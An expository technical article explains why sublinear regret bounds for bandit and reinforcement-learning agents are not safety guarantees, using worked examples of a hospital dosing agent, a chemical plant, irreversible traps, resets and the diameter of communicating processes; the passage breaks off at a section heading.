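# Misreading regret guarantees as safety guarantees

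## What a regret bound says

In machine learning theory, regret is the gap between the total reward a learning agent earned and the total some reference policy would have earned over the same number of decisions. A regret bound is a theorem that gives an upper limit on this gap. Researchers prove such bounds mainly to compare learning algorithms, and a tight bound is usually a fair sign that an algorithm learns efficiently. People also cite these bounds to argue that an agent is safe to deploy because it has sublinear regret. Whether the mathematical result supports that claim about harm depends on details that the phrase "sublinear regret" leaves out.

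A hypothetical hospital is considering an agent that sets drug doses. The agent will make T = 1,000,000 dosing decisions, and after each one the hospital will record a loss between 0, for the best possible outcome, and 1, for the worst, a death caused by the dose. The developer supplies a proof that the agent's regret is at most √T, which is 1,000. The hospital has to decide whether this bound, which seems small next to a million decisions, is a reason to use the agent.

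### Regret in symbols

Write x_t for what the agent knows about the patient at decision t (weight, age, kidney function), a_t for the dose it picks, and ℓ_t(a) for the loss that dose a would bring. Let Π be a set of dosing rules, each of which turns patient data into a dose. The regret over T decisions is

$$R_T \;=\; \sum_{t=1}^{T} \ell_t(a_t) \;-\; \min_{\pi \in \Pi} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \ell_t(\pi(x_t)).$$

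Regret is the agent's total loss minus the total loss that the best single rule in Π would have had on the same patients. If reward is one minus loss, regret is also the reference policy's total reward minus the agent's. T is the horizon, and the comparator is the reference policy or the class Π that supplies it.

Regret is a difference, so a regret bound alone does not limit the absolute level of harm. If the best rule in Π has a total loss of 20,000, a regret bound of 1,000 means the agent loses at most 21,000. If even the best rule loses 300,000, the same bound allows the agent to lose 301,000.

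A guessing game in *Should Have Known Better* (Recht, 2026) shows how much regret depends on the comparator. One player fixes a sequence of reds and blues in advance, and the other guesses a color each round. Measured against a comparator that knows the whole sequence, a player who guesses at random has very large regret, because the comparator is right every time and the guesser only half the time. A second comparator also knows the sequence but must name the same color in every round. If red and blue come up equally often, this comparator is also right half the time, so random guessing has regret close to zero, even though the guesser has played no better.

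Regret is sublinear when it grows more slowly than the horizon T, so that the average regret per decision, R_T/T, goes to zero. A bound of √T is sublinear. It allows a total regret of 100 over 10,000 decisions (an average of 0.01 each) and 1,000 over a million (an average of 0.001). The total allowed keeps growing even as the average falls, and the bound allows large losses early on.

### Bandits, Markov decision processes and exploration

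Most regret theorems concern one of two models. In a multi-armed bandit, an algorithm chooses one of K actions ("arms") in each of T rounds and collects a reward. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (Slivkins, 2019) describes the basic version, in which each arm has a fixed reward distribution. The algorithm does not know these distributions and sees only the reward of the arm it chose. In a contextual bandit, the algorithm also receives information about each case before choosing, so it has to learn a policy that maps contexts to arms. The dosing agent fits this second model if each patient is a new case and one patient's dose does not affect the next patient.

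A Markov decision process drops that last condition. It has states, actions, rewards, and a rule that gives the probability of each next state from the current state and action. The agent's actions now change the states it faces later, as when today's dose of a drug affects how well the kidneys clear tomorrow's. In the episodic version, the process returns to a starting state after a fixed number of steps, and regret is how far the agent's policy falls short of the best policy from that state, summed over the episodes. An episode could be one patient's hospital stay, with the process resetting when the next patient arrives.

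In both models the agent must explore, which means choosing actions partly to learn from them. Suppose the standard dose has an average loss of 0.10 and a new, untried dose would have 0.05. An agent that never tries the new dose incurs regret of 0.05 per patient, or 50,000 over the million decisions, which is fifty times the bound. The agent cannot tell in advance whether it is in this hospital or in one where the new dose is worse. An algorithm that guarantees low regret in both must therefore give the new dose to some patients in each, including the hospital where it does harm.

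A standard family of algorithms, the upper confidence bound methods, makes the mechanism explicit. For rewards between 0 and 1, the version that Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi (2012), in *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems*, analyze gives each arm i the score

$$\hat{\mu}_i + \sqrt{\frac{\alpha \ln t}{2\,n_i}},$$

where $\hat{\mu}_i$ is the arm's average reward so far, n_i is the number of times the algorithm has chosen it, and α is a constant above 2. The algorithm picks the arm with the highest score. An arm with few trials has a large second term, so the algorithm picks it because its effects are uncertain. The name for this principle is optimism in the face of uncertainty, and it is close to the opposite of what a cautious doctor would do with an unfamiliar dose.

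Some exploration is unavoidable. Lai and Robbins proved in 1985 that the expected regret of any reasonable bandit algorithm grows at least as fast as log T. *Regret Tail Characterization of Optimal Bandit Algorithms with Generic Rewards* (Panda and Agrawal, 2026) gives a form of this result in which an algorithm that meets the limit exactly still chooses each inferior arm about log T / D times, where D measures how hard it is to mistake that arm for one at least as good as the best. The algorithm therefore has to use an inferior arm more often when it is harder to tell from the best one. Exploration is unnecessary only under full feedback, where the agent learns after each round what every action would have earned. An investor can look up the day's return on shares she did not buy, but a hospital does not observe what another dose would have done to the same patient.

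### The parts of a regret theorem

The meaning of a regret theorem depends on the loss scale, the comparator, the class of environments, the horizon, the constants, and the sense in which the bound holds. The developer's "at most √T" specifies very few of these.

Someone has to choose the loss scale. If a death counts as 1 and a day of nausea as 0.01, then a hundred days of nausea count as much as a death, and the theorem applies to the total whether or not that weighting is reasonable. Using such a scale also assumes that losses have an upper limit. *Learning When Not to Learn* (2025), a paper on bandits with irreparable losses, points out that most algorithms with regret bounds assume in some way that the expected regret of any single action is bounded, and that this assumption fails where one action can be catastrophic.

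The class of environments is the set of environments that the proof covers. In a stochastic bandit, each arm's rewards come from a fixed distribution, while in an adversarial bandit they can be arbitrary, as in Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi's example of a rigged casino whose owner sets every payout. Bounds for the narrower, stochastic class are often much smaller. With full feedback and A actions, for instance, the best rates are of order √(T log A) against an adversary and (log A)/Δ in the stochastic case, where Δ is the gap between the best action and the second-best. If the developer proved the dosing bound for a stochastic class and resistant bacteria then change how patients respond, the bound no longer applies, because the rewards no longer come from a fixed distribution.

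Some bounds hold only at a horizon T fixed in advance, while others ("anytime" bounds) hold at every step. An anytime bound of √t would limit the dosing agent's regret to 100 after its first 10,000 decisions. A bound that holds only at T = 1,000,000 gives no such intermediate figure.

Constants tend to vanish in summaries, because the usual notation drops them. Bongole, Zamani and colleagues (2026), in *Worst-Case Bayesian CVaR Regret Bounds for Episodic Markov Decision Processes*, write one out in full, for a well-known algorithm called UCBVI-BF:

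$$30HL\sqrt{SAK} + 2500H^2S^2AL^2 + 4H^{3/2}\sqrt{KL}, \qquad L = \log\frac{5HSAT}{\delta}.$$

Here S is the number of states, A the number of actions, H the number of steps in an episode, K the number of episodes, T = KH the total number of steps, and δ the share of runs in which the bound may fail. The bound grows with √T, as a summary would correctly say, but even with two states, two actions and two steps per episode, the middle term is 80,000 before multiplication by L². The dosing case uses √T alone, which favors the developer.

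### Three senses in which a bound can hold

The regret R_T is random because it depends on which patients arrive, how they respond, and any randomness in the agent's choices. Theorems commonly handle this randomness in one of three ways, each of which gives a different kind of guarantee. In the table, M is an environment (one hospital with its patient population), 𝓜 is the class of environments that the theorem covers, and B and B_δ are the ceilings on regret. The prior μ is the set of probabilities that the agent's designers give to the possible environments before seeing any data.

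| Form | Formula | What it averages over |
|---|---|---|
| Expected bound | $\mathbb{E}_M[R_T] \le B$ for every $M \in \mathcal{M}$ | All the ways a run could go in one environment |
| High-probability bound | $\mathbb{P}_M(R_T > B_\delta) \le \delta$ for every $M \in \mathcal{M}$ | Nothing; it limits the share of runs above the ceiling |
| Bayesian bound | $\mathbb{E}_{M \sim \mu}\big[\mathbb{E}_M[R_T]\big] \le B$ | Runs, and also environments drawn from the prior |

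For the dosing agent, an expected bound of 1,000 means that if the same hospital could run the whole deployment many times from scratch, the regret averaged across those repetitions would be at most 1,000. Minimizing expected regret is the field's classical objective, but Panda and Agrawal note that algorithms that are optimal by this measure can still have heavy regret tails.

With a high-probability bound at δ = 0.05, the regret would exceed the ceiling in at most one run in twenty. The ceiling depends on δ and usually rises as δ shrinks. *A Survey of Online Experiment Design with the Stochastic Multi-Armed Bandit* (2015) recommends attention to high-probability bounds in medicine and finance, where results can vary widely between runs and the stakes are high.

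With a Bayesian bound, each repetition instead takes place in a new hospital, drawn at random according to the prior. *Exploration and Persuasion* (2024) compares Bayesian regret with the more typical kind of result, which holds uniformly over all problem instances. The uniform kind is stronger because a bound that holds in every environment also holds on average under any prior. Bongole and colleagues use this step to turn a high-probability bound into a Bayesian one. A Bayesian bound doesn't imply a uniform one, since average regret can be small while regret is large in an environment to which the prior gives little weight, and the prior may be wrong.

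Papers use "expected regret" for two different quantities. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi reserve the term for a comparison with the action that turned out best in the run, and use "pseudo-regret" for a comparison with the action that is best on average. Pseudo-regret is never larger than expected regret in their sense. In stochastic bandits, pseudo-regret can be as low as order log T, while random fluctuation generally keeps provable bounds on their expected regret at order √T or above. Panda and Agrawal, like many others, call pseudo-regret "expected regret". A developer who reports "logarithmic expected regret" probably means pseudo-regret too, though the formula is a more reliable guide than the name.

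### What the theory was built for

Regret theory is about learning efficiently when errors are tolerable. Slivkins lists fourteen areas of application, and in most of them the reward is something like clicks, revenue or connection quality. If a website shows a few thousand visitors the wrong headline, little is lost and its operators learn from the result. Recht reports that students invariably ask why anyone should care about regret. Recht's *Arbitrary Geometry* (2026) gives a justification more internal to the theory, which is that adversarial regret bounds may not be useful in themselves but imply results that people want, such as guarantees that a predictor will work on new data.

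Medicine is the oldest entry on Slivkins's list. William Thompson introduced bandit problems in 1933 with clinical trials in mind, hoping to spare patients the worse treatment. This history is probably the best argument for treating regret as a measure of harm, because regret in a trial of two drugs is the number of patients who received the worse one, multiplied by how much worse it was. But doctors leave treatments they believe could be disastrous out of trials. A learning agent that can choose any dose has no such filter unless someone builds one. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) argue that nearly all of learning theory assumes an agent can recover from any error, which lets algorithms "cheerfully try all possible behaviors".

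Control engineers, who have long had to keep aircraft flying while a controller adapts, want guarantees other than a regret bound. Gibson and Acharya (2025), in *Regret Analysis*, describe two standard aims of adaptive control, which are to prove that every changing quantity in the system stays bounded and that the error shrinks toward zero over time. They doubt that a controller still injecting exploratory signals belongs in an aircraft in flight. *Consistent Model Chasing Is Minimax Optimal* (Ho, 2026) makes the contrast exact for a simple unstable system with an unknown parameter, where the aim is to minimize the largest deviation the system ever reaches. The best controller for this aim does no deliberate exploring, and regret certificates are "blind to the worst-case peak in both directions".

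The vocabulary can make a regret bound sound like a safety guarantee. "No-regret" means that regret is sublinear, so a no-regret agent's total regret may still grow forever. "With high probability" means with probability at least 1 − δ, where δ may be one in a billion or one in twenty. Some papers even use the word "safety" for a regret bound. *Learning Safely Without Knowing the World* (Hu, Cai and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2026) defines "baseline safety" as near-constant cumulative regret against a trusted policy, calls it a safety net, and gives a standard-of-care medical protocol as an example of such a policy. The paper's bound is of order log² T, which is far smaller than √T for large T. This is a strong result, but it bounds an expected total, which the name "baseline safety" does not make clear.

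Other work distinguishes regret guarantees from safety guarantees. *The Good, the Bad, and the Sampled* (2025) studies algorithms that decide when to run a test and when to rely on a prediction. One half of its theorem bounds regret. The other half, proved separately, guarantees safety in the sense that the algorithm tests whenever the baseline policy would test and gives the same prediction whenever the baseline would predict. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) derives a limit on excess harm from a regret bound, but only after including a harm rate in the objective and adding an assumption about the problem (a margin condition). A regret bound can therefore sometimes establish safety, given premises that have to be stated and checked.

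For the dosing agent, or any other agent that comes with a regret theorem, the checking comes down to four questions:

1. How much loss does the bound permit at the actual horizon, with its constants included, and how bad could that loss be?
2. Can the agent take an action that nobody can undo, and would the comparator have to live with the consequences?
3. Does the bound limit the regret of the single run that will take place, or only an average over runs?
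4. Does the guarantee depend on a prior, and what remains of it if that prior is wrong?

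## How much harm a sublinear bound permits

A death counts as a loss of 1, so the hospital can convert the developer's bound into a number of deaths. Suppose the agent kills 1,000 patients whom the best rule in Π would have treated without loss, and matches that rule on everyone else. Its regret is then 1,000, the most that the bound √T allows over a million decisions. All 1,000 deaths can fall among the first 1,000 patients, because the bound limits only the total after the last decision. The average regret is still just 0.001 per decision, and that figure would probably appear in a short summary of the theorem. A real agent may never behave like this, but the theorem alone does not rule it out.

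An anytime bound of √t would at least spread the deaths out. It allows at most 31 in the first 1,000 decisions, and the kth death cannot come before decision k². By the millionth decision, it still allows 1,000 deaths.

Learning algorithms take many of their risks early. Garivier, Ménard and Stoltz (2016), in *Explore First, Exploit Next*, proved that regret in a bandit problem grows almost linearly at first, while the algorithm has too little data to tell the arms apart. One of their theorems covers every algorithm that uses the best arm at least as often as random choice would. Such an algorithm uses each inferior arm at least half as often as random choice would during the first 1/(8D) decisions, where D again measures how hard it is to mistake the inferior arm for the best one. If one dose kills 1 patient in 10,000 and another kills 2 in 10,000, this phase lasts about 3,200 patients,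 and on average at least 800 of them get the worse dose. Few of the 800 would die from it, since both doses are fairly safe. But the phase gets longer as the harm gets rarer, because rare deaths take more patients to detect.

A hospital would also probably shut the system down long before the thousandth death, so the system would never make the later, better decisions that bring the average down. *The Survival Bandit Problem* (2022) studies this situation in a bandit whose run stops once the cumulative reward falls below a preset threshold. No policy can achieve sublinear regret in this setting. The paper splits the regret into two components, the ordinary regret of runs that survive and the probability of ruin, and an ordinary regret bound covers only the first.

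### Many small losses or a few deaths

The bound permits more than a thousand deaths. Suppose dose A gives every patient mild nausea, with a loss of 0.02, while dose B kills 2.1% of patients and leaves the rest well. The average loss is 0.020 with dose A and 0.021 with dose B. An agent that always chooses dose B has an expected regret of 0.001 per patient, or 1,000 over the whole deployment, and about 21,000 patients die who would have survived with dose A. An anytime bound does not rule this out either, since the expected regret after t patients, 0.001t, stays below √t until the millionth patient.

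Regret is a sum of shortfalls, so it doesn't show how each one came about. Dann, Lattimore and Brunskill (2017) make the same criticism in *Unifying PAC and Regret*, using drug treatment as their example. A regret bound cannot distinguish rare severe complications from frequent minor side effects. They also prove that for any bound on regret that grows without limit, however slowly, some algorithm stays within it in some environment and still makes infinitely many mistakes. Even with an optimal regret bound, they write, infinitely many patients could receive the worst possible treatment.

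Ho gives a control-theory version, in which the cost is 1 whenever the system strays outside a set range and 0 otherwise. A controller that sends occasional test signals makes at most three such mistakes around each later signal. It can make its regret grow as slowly as anyone likes by spacing the signals increasingly far apart. But its largest deviation has no limit, because the cost is 1 whether the system strays slightly or enormously.

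### Raising the cost of a death

A developer could raise the loss for a death from 1 to C and leave all other losses as they are. This would give the agent a much stronger reason to avoid deaths, but it would also raise the developer's regret bound from √T to C√T, because regret bounds scale with the range of possible losses. *Adaptation to the Range in K-Armed Bandits* (Hadiji and Stoltz, 2020) gives bounds with an explicit factor M − m, the highest possible payoff minus the lowest.

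In the nausea example, the best rule has a total loss of 20,000 and causes no deaths. The agent's total loss can be at most 20,000 + 1,000C, and each death uses up C of it, so the permitted number of deaths is

$$\frac{20{,}000 + 1{,}000\,C}{C} \;=\; 1{,}000 + \frac{20{,}000}{C}.$$

With C = 1, this is the 21,000 found above. With C = 1,000, it falls to 1,020, because the agent can no longer trade many cases of nausea for a few deaths. Raising C further has almost no effect. At C = 1,000,000 the number is 1,000, and no value of C brings it lower.

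An upper confidence bound method gives rarely tried arms an exploration bonus, which has to be large enough to cover the range of possible losses. Multiplying the loss assigned to a death by C makes each observed death count for more, but it also multiplies the bonus by C, so the agent explores untried doses about as much as before.

Constants matter here too. Hadiji and Stoltz give an algorithm that works without knowing the range in advance. For two doses and a million patients, its bound on expected regret comes to about 11,900 times the range, so it permits nearly 11,900 deaths where the developer's √T permits 1,000. Better algorithms and proofs can lower such figures, but only to a point. Hadiji and Stoltz cite a classical result that for every strategy there is some bandit problem, with payoffs between 0 and 1, where the expected regret is at least

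$$\frac{1}{20}\min\{\sqrt{KT},\,T\},$$

with K the number of arms. For two doses and a million patients this is about 71. No strategy that learns only from the outcomes of its own choices can promise less in every such problem. (With unbounded losses, as in *Learning When Not to Learn*, there is no range to multiply by.)

### Sums and products

Adding up deaths makes sense for the hospital because the agent goes on to treat other patients after each one. But some harms can happen only once. Suppose a similar agent runs a chemical plant that an explosion would destroy. The operator then needs to know the chance that no explosion ever happens, which is the product of the chances of getting through each step.

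Suppose the chance of an explosion at step t, given none before, is 0.1/√t. It starts at 10% and falls steadily, as one would hope from an agent that learns. If the loss at each step is the chance of an explosion, and the comparator never risks one, then the regret over T steps is the sum of these chances. This is roughly 0.2√T, so the regret is sublinear.

| Steps T | Average chance per step | Sum of the chances | Chance of no explosion |
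|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.019 | 1.9 | 15% |
| 10,000 | 0.002 | 19.9 | about 2 in a billion |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0002 | 199.9 | about 1 in 10⁸⁷ |

As the runs get longer from one row to the next, the average regret improves, but the chance of surviving without an explosion drops sharply.

Two inequalities give the exact relation between the sum and the product. If the comparator is perfectly safe and R_T is the sum of the agent's chances of catastrophe, then

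$$1 - e^{-R_T} \;\le\; \mathbb{P}(\text{catastrophe}) \;\le\; R_T.$$

The left side holds because 1 − p is never more than e^(−p). The right side is a special case of a lemma that *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) proves for comparators that may be imperfect. Neither side requires the steps to be independent, since each chance is conditional on no earlier catastrophe.

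A total regret of 0.01 means the chance of catastrophe is at most 1%, while a total regret of 1 means it is at least 63%. A regret theorem gives only an upper bound on total regret, R_T, and a bound of 1 or more doesn't limit the chance of catastrophe, since no probability exceeds 1. A bound of √T is at least 1 at every horizon T, so it never limits the chance of a catastrophe that can happen only once.

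The plant's operator needs subconstant regret, where the total, not just the average, goes to zero as T grows. The total cannot shrink during a run, because each step adds a chance of destroying the plant that is zero or more. T grows across separate deployments with longer planned lengths, and an agent planned for a longer deployment has to be more careful at each step. If the chance is 1/T at every step, the total is 1 whatever the length, and the plant survives with a probability of about 37%. The average chance per step has to fall faster than 1/T for the total to go to zero.

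Total harm that stays constant as T grows is much better than harm that grows as √T over a long deployment, but it can still be large. *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) has "zero constraint violation" in its subtitle, and one of its theorems bounds the total violation of safety constraints by d·t_s, where d is the most that an episode can violate them and t_s is the number of episodes in an initial estimation phase. The agent may run unsafe policies throughout that phase, and afterwards, with high probability, it runs only safe ones. The bound does not depend on T, so the average violation goes to zero over a long deployment, but the theorem would still hold if the agent caused an explosion in the first t_s episodes.

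A multiplicative objective isn't enough by itself either. Plaut and colleagues cite earlier bandit work by Barman and colleagues that bounds regret in the geometric mean of the payoffs, which is the Tth root of their product. If each payoff is the chance of avoiding catastrophe at that step, the geometric mean for the 10,000-step plant is about 0.998, while the product is the 2 in a billion from the table. A bound that drives regret in the geometric mean to zero guarantees only that the average chance of catastrophe per step goes to zero.

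An algorithm that learns only by trial and error cannot achieve subconstant regret on all bandit problems, because the lower bound of √(KT)/20 grows with T. The algorithms that achieve subconstant regret have another source of information, such as a mentor.

### When the bound exceeds the worst possible outcome

So far the developer's bound has been exactly √T. Published bounds also have constants and extra terms, which can make a bound larger than the greatest possible loss and therefore vacuous. Checking for this takes a few lines of arithmetic.

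The UCBVI-BF bound quoted earlier shows how large this harm can be. *Minimax Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning* (Azar, Osband and Munos, 2017) introduced the algorithm for episodic Markov decision processes. The name stands for upper confidence bound value iteration, with a bonus based on the Bernstein and Freedman inequalities. Before each episode, the algorithm uses past counts to estimate how likely each action is to lead to each next state. It then works backward from the last step, computing the value of every action in every state and adding a bonus where it has little data. During the episode, it always takes the action with the highest value, including the bonus.

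In one version of the dosing problem, each episode is a hospital stay. The patient gets H = 10 doses per stay, each at one of A = 5 levels, and is always in one of S = 10 conditions. K is the number of stays, T = KH = 10K is the total number of doses, and the bound may fail with probability δ = 0.01. Each dose earns a reward between 0 and 1, so regret can be at most 10 per stay and KH = 10K in total, a limit that Bongole and colleagues also state.

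With these values, L = ln(5HSAT/δ) = ln(2,500,000 K). The bound's first term, 30HL√(SAK), is 300 × √50 × L√K, or about 2,121 L√K. The middle term, 2500H²S²AL², is 2500 × 100 × 100 × 5 × L², or 125,000,000 L². The last term, 4H^(3/2)√(KL), is about 126 √(KL).

| Stays K | L | First term | Middle term | Last term | Bound | Largest possible regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁶ | 28.5 | 6.1 × 10⁷ | 1.02 × 10¹¹ | 6.8 × 10⁵ | 1.02 × 10¹¹ | 10⁷ |
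| 2 × 10¹⁰ | 38.5 | 1.2 × 10¹⁰ | 1.85 × 10¹¹ | 1.1 × 10⁸ | 1.96 × 10¹¹ | 2 × 10¹¹ |
| 10¹² | 42.4 | 9.0 × 10¹⁰ | 2.24 × 10¹¹ | 8.2 × 10⁸ | 3.15 × 10¹¹ | 10¹³ |

After a million stays, the bound is about 10,000 times the largest possible regret, so an agent that earned nothing in every stay would satisfy it. The bound drops below the maximum only at about 2 × 10¹⁰ stays, more than two for every person alive. Even at 10¹² stays, it permits more than 31 billion stays in which the patient gets none of the available benefit.

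This is easy to miss in the usual summary of the theorem. Azar and colleagues note that once T reaches H³S³A, the bound is of order √(HSAT), up to logarithmic factors. In this example that happens at 500,000 stays, when the full bound is still about 19,000 times the maximum. The summary drops the middle term, which remains the largest part of the bound until roughly 7 × 10¹² stays.

Dann and colleagues propose a guarantee called Uniform-PAC, which is closer to a count of harms. With high probability, it limits the number of episodes in which the agent's policy falls short of the best one by more than ε, for every threshold ε at once. Unlike a regret bound, this limit does not grow with the length of the deployment, but it can still be large. For the sizes used here and a threshold of 5, half of what a stay can earn, the leading term for their algorithm gives a limit of 200,000 bad stays,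 ignoring constants and logarithms.

### Loose bounds and measured regret

The developer can reply that upper bounds are often very loose and that the agent's actual regret will be far lower. This is probably true of UCBVI-BF. Drago, Mussi and Metelli (2025), in *A Refined Analysis of UCBVI*, reworked the proof and reduced the middle constant from 2,500 to about 1,674. With their constants, the bound in the hospital example becomes informative at about 1.4 × 10¹⁰ stays instead of 2 × 10¹⁰. They also found that the original bound appears to be missing a factor of e, about 2.7. With that factor restored, the original bound would become informative only at about 6 × 10¹⁰ stays, which makes their improvement larger.

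In their experiments, UCBVI-BF performed much better than either bound guarantees. In randomly generated environments with three states and three actions, both versions of it did far better than two competing algorithms, whose regret was beginning to level off by a million episodes. Both versions also showed clearly sublinear regret in RiverSwim, a standard test in which a swimmer must learn to keep going against the current. Yet for the random environments with ten steps per episode, even the improved bound at a million episodes is over 300 times the largest possible regret, if δ is 0.01. The bound therefore rules out no possible amount of regret there, even though the algorithm was learning well.

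A bound is loose partly because it has to hold in every environment of its class, including the worst, and most environments are easier. For the same reason, measured regret cannot be treated as part of the theorem's guarantee. It describes only the environments that someone tried. Drago and colleagues averaged over ten runs in the random environments and four in RiverSwim, which is reasonable for comparing algorithms but provides very little evidence about rare disasters. Ten runs without a disaster are compatible, at the usual 95% level, with a disaster in a quarter of all runs.

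The developer may also have changed the algorithm. The proof sets the size of the exploration bonuses, and smaller bonuses usually make an agent learn faster in practice. Drago and colleagues shrank the bonuses, which cut regret in their experiments by a factor of about 1.9, and proved a new theorem for the smaller ones. If a developer shrinks them further by trial and error, the deployed agent may perform better still, but neither theorem covers it.

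Even a tight bound would allow many patients to be harmed. Suppose someone proved that regret in the hospital example is at most √(HSAT), with no constants, logarithms or extra terms. The known lower bound is of the same order, so little improvement is possible. For a million stays, the bound is about 70,700, which would allow 7,070 patients to lose the entire benefit of treatment.

Low measured regret can be good evidence that an agent behaves well, and a hospital could reasonably give it more weight than a vacuous theorem. The safety claim then depends on the tests, so the hospital has to ask, as with any trial, how many patients they included, how closely those patients resembled its own, and whether the tests covered the drug combinations and kidney failure that can make a dose fatal.

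## Irreversible actions and the choice of comparator

If an explosion destroys the chemical plant, the agent cannot undo the loss. Most regret theorems exclude actions with such irreversible effects from their models. A trap is an action that permanently loses a substantial share of the reward still attainable. The second check on a regret theorem is whether the environments it covers contain traps. If they do, it also matters whether the comparator is subject to the damage the agent has done.

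### Heaven or Hell

An agent faces two buttons, A and B. One leads to Heaven, where every step earns a reward of 1, and the other leads to Hell, where every step earns 0. Neither place has an exit, so the first press decides the reward for all T steps. In world X, button A leads to Heaven, and in world Y, button B does. Before pressing a button, the agent has no way to tell which world it is in.

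Any rule for choosing amounts to a probability p of pressing A. The best policy earns T in either world. The agent's expected regret is (1 − p)T in world X and pT in world Y. These add up to T, so at least one is T/2 or more, which is 500,000 over a million steps. Because T/2 grows linearly with T, no sublinear bound can hold in both worlds.

Plaut and colleagues call this the "Heaven or Hell" problem, but the idea is older. Hutter (2000), in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*, first considers pure prediction, where a guess has no effect on what comes next. If the best predictor makes E errors, a universal predictor makes only about √E more. Hutter then finds that no similar bound holds for an agent that acts. One example is a pair of environments in which the agent's first output decides all later reward.

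Caution doesn't guarantee low regret. Suppose a familiar action gives a reward of 0.5 at every step, while an untried one leads to Heaven in one world and to Hell in the other. If the agent first tries it at step τ (with τ = T + 1 if it never does), its regret is (τ − 1)/2 in the good world and (T − τ + 1)/2 in the bad one. These sum to T/2 whatever τ is, so the regret is at least T/4 in one of the worlds. An agent that never tries the unknown action is perfectly safe, but its regret in the good world is T/2, the same as that of an agent that goes straight to Hell in the bad world. Regret alone therefore can't be used to distinguish a safe agent that misses Heaven from one that ends up in Hell.

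A theorem that guarantees sublinear regret must therefore exclude at least one world from every such pair. This exclusion usually appears as a modeling assumption that looks technical, and seldom as the explicit statement "we assume there are no traps".

### Resets

Bandit theorems assume that no harm carries over from one decision to the next. Episodic theorems, such as the one for UCBVI-BF, assume only that no harm carries over from one episode to the next, because the process resets in between.

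Resets make the two-button problem easy. If the agent returns to the buttons every 10 steps, and the same button always leads to Heaven, it needs at most one bad episode to learn which button to press. Its total regret is then at most 10, however long the deployment. Without resets, an agent that chooses by coin flip has an expected regret of 500,000 over a million steps. An episode can still contain a trap, such as a patient's death on the first day of a stay. In the theorem, that death adds at most 10 to the regret, which is the most reward the stay could have earned, and the next episode starts with a new patient.

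The assumption is reasonable for a patient's own body, since one patient's kidney damage does not pass to the next. But heavy use of an antibiotic can breed resistant bacteria that infect later patients in the ward, and nurses who have seen the agent get a thousand doses right may stop checking the next one. A hospital can test the assumption by listing all the ways one patient's treatment could affect later patients. If any of these could cause serious harm, the episodic theorem does not cover that harm.

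### Communicating processes and the diameter

Some theorems do without resets and assume that the agent can always find its own way back. In a communicating Markov decision process, some policy leads from any state to any other. Jaksch, Ortner and Auer (2010), in *Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning*, measure how long the way back can be. Write T(s′ | M, π, s) for the number of steps that policy π takes to get from state s to state s′ in process M. The diameter is

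$$D(M) \;=\; \max_{s \neq s'} \; \min_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}\big[T(s' \mid M, \pi, s)\big],$$

the expected time of the quickest route between the two states that are hardest to connect.

Their algorithm, UCRL2, is another case of optimism in the face of uncertainty. It keeps a set of all the processes that are statistically plausible given the data so far, picks the one that promises the highest average reward, and follows a policy that is nearly optimal for it. It recomputes the policy whenever the number of times it has tried some action in some state has doubled. With probability at least 1 − δ, its regret after T steps is at most

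$$34\,D\,S\,\sqrt{A\,T \log(T/\delta)},$$

where S is the number of states and A the number of actions. The learner does not need to know D. Someone who relies on the theorem does, because without D the formula gives no number.

The bound is large even for modest diameters. With ten states, five actions and δ = 0.01, the bound falls below T, the largest possible regret, only after about 1.5 billion steps if D is 10, and about 20 trillion if D is 1,000.

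If Hell has an exit that opens with probability ε at each step, the average wait is 1/ε steps, so the diameter is at least 1/ε. An exit that opens once in a million steps on average, for example, gives a diameter of at least a million. If Hell has no exit, the expected time from Hell to Heaven is infinite under every policy, so the diameter and the bound are both infinite.

A better algorithm would not remove the diameter from the regret bound. Jaksch and colleagues prove that, for suitable sizes of S, A, D and T, every algorithm has an expected regret of at least 0.015√(DSAT) after T steps on some process with S states, A actions and diameter D. With ten states, ten actions and a million steps, this lower bound is 1,500 for a diameter of 100 and 15,000 for a diameter of 10,000. They explain that exploration can take the learner into a "bad part" of the process, and it may need up to D steps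 to get out.

The same reasoning limits how bad a single action can be. If the agent can get back to where it was in at most D steps on average, where D is the diameter, and each step earns at most 1, no action reduces expected reward by more than D + 1. The UCRL2 bound is smaller than T, and therefore informative, only if D is below √T/34, which rules out traps. Over a trillion steps, D must be under 30,000, so the worst possible mistake loses less than 30,000 in expected reward.

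However, a process can have an infinite diameter even if none of its irreversible transitions does any harm. A newly installed machine, for example, may never return to its factory settings, and nothing is lost. *REGAL* (2012) extends the UCRL2 result to some processes of this kind by replacing the diameter with a smaller quantity, and *Near Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in Non-Communicating Markov Decision Processes* (2018) includes an example with infinite diameter in which one algorithm's regret still grows only as √T. A reader who finds an irreversible transition in the model therefore has to check what it leads to.

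The assumption remains common in newer work. *Asymptotically optimal regret in communicating Markov decision processes* (2025) includes it in the title, and one of its theorems bounds the constant that governs the best achievable long-run regret above by a multiple of the cube of the diameter.

### Recoverability in general environments

In *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments*, Leike, Lattimore and colleagues (2016) study a much wider class of environments, in which the next observation may depend on the whole history. They note that worst-case regret in such classes is linear because the agent can fall into a trap, and they explicitly assume that the environment is recoverable. To define this, they compare two agents at step t, one that has acted optimally from the start and one that has followed the worst possible policy until step t and then switches to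 the optimal one. The environment is recoverable if the difference between their expected future values shrinks to zero as t grows. In Heaven or Hell the difference stays at its maximum, so the assumption fails.

Thompson sampling provably has sublinear regret if the environment is recoverable and the agent's discounting of future reward meets some conditions. This algorithm draws an environment at random from its current beliefs, acts optimally for that environment for a while, and then draws again. Recoverability is a stronger assumption than it may look, because the agent must lose less reward in recovering as time passes. If the agent discounts at a fixed rate, so that it always looks about equally far ahead, even a partially observed communicating process can fail to satisfy the assumption.

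### Regret on the agent's own path

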